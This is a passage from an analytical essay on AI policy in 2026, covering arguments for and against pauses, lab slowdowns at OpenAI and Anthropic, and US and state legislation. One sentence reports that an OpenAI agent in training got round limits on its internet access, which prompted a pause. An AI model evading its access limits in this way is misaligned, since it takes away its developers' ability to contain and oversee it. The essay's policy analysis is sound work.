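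Foresight can also increase S, if people foresee a disaster that would strike both sides. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. A government that believed this would gain enormously from mutual restraint. But Scher and colleagues also judged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. So far, governments have found forecasts of military advantage more persuasive, probably because they have plenty of experience of it.

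Amodei's own position shows how strong this pressure is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower development but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development immediately to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

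Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. That leaves little time to negotiate with China, so Lifland's plan depends on the pause itself changing Chinese leaders' minds. But his criticism of Amodei seems right, since a country cannot slow down for longer than its lead unless its rivals slow down too.

### Discoveries in other fields

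The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argued in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that a deep understanding of the world is inherently dual-use, so an AI that is good at finding useful truths will also find closely related truths that are dangerous. Making the AI obey its users does not solve this, because some users will want the dangerous knowledge. On this view, the weapon to fear from AI research may be a pathogen or a chemical that nobody would otherwise have found for decades, rather than an AI.

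This could be a reason to make AI the main point of control. Governments cannot foresee which of ten thousand laboratories will accidentally discover a weapon like tabun, but they can find the large data centres. If future discoveries depend on a few very capable models, a rule about who may use them, and for what, would cover many fields at once without anyone having to predict the discoveries.

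The same argument can also make control look futile. A model with enough capability in immunology to design vaccines could probably also be used to defeat them, and nobody knows how to remove the second ability while keeping the first. Some dangerous discoveries will also not need a large model. A small company ran the program that designed toxic molecules in 2022, using computing power far below any compute threshold.

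Nielsen is probably right that AI will speed up both kinds of discovery, although nobody has measured by how much. His argument is less convincing as a reason for giving up on control, because making a weapon takes more than knowing how. Someone with a better bomb design still needs enriched uranium, and someone who designs a pathogen still needs DNA. If AI shortens the time between a discovery and its misuse, controls on materials and purpose-based bans become more valuable.

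### What the laboratories did in 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading company, having democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace, and coordinating with China. Employees of the leading laboratories made a similar appeal in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

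The same month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It did so after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported at the time. OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit.

Anthropic's pause was different because no incident had prompted it. The company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people want. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, it grows by about 27 per cent in six weeks. Anthropic lost less progress than that because it continued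 its smaller-scale research (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

Outsiders cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The company also disclosed the delay to investors in October, before it sold shares to the public, and released new models in November as usual. The blogger accepts that the delay was probably real, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. This is weak verification, but a rival government would have even less.

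Anthropic now also waits 14 days before it uses a new leading model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. The rule is meant to prevent a model from building its own successor without human involvement. It would restrict how companies do research without forbidding any subject. An inspector would have to decide which experiments count as safety work, and many could also count as work on making models more capable, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

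### What governments did

At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei writes that the accord encourages steps similar to those in his proposal for evaluators.

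The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, which Axios reported under their American name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The channel might eventually help with verification, but it does not limit anyone's AI training. The governments have not yet agreed on anything that inspectors could check.

American law may change after the elections of November 2026. The Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause the development of systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is working. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill was still in committee when Landes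 described it in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

Trump opposes binding rules on AI. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. By Lau and colleagues' figures, at least 11 of those senators and about 31 of those representatives would have to come from outside the Democratic majorities. Wiblin expects a strong bill to have great difficulty getting these votes, but thinks measures such as tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against model theft could win support from both parties.

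Federal rules can also disappear quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Some states have moved faster. According to AI Policy Daily, New York has begun to register AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in November California announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories.

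### Has any state restricted AI research itself?

No state appears to have forbidden its own scientists to study how to make AI more capable. The EU's AI Act exempts models that developers make and use solely for scientific research, and it does not apply to systems that serve only military purposes. New York's law regulates companies according to their revenue. American export controls restrict who can buy chips, which makes research harder in China but leaves American laboratories free to continue. The rules that come closest to controlling research, such as the Sanders–Casar pause and Amodei's waiting period, are still proposals.

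The pauses of 2026 stopped some research for a few weeks, but the companies chose them and decided when to end them. They show that a leading laboratory can slow down without losing its position at once, but they are weak evidence about a rule that lasts for years, because each company knew it could start again as soon as a rival got too close.

American voters have restricted AI's inputs more directly than Congress has. Landes reports that about 33 of November's roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres ended in new restrictions. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and the strain on local services. If enough towns refuse to host data centres, they may unintentionally slow the largest training runs.
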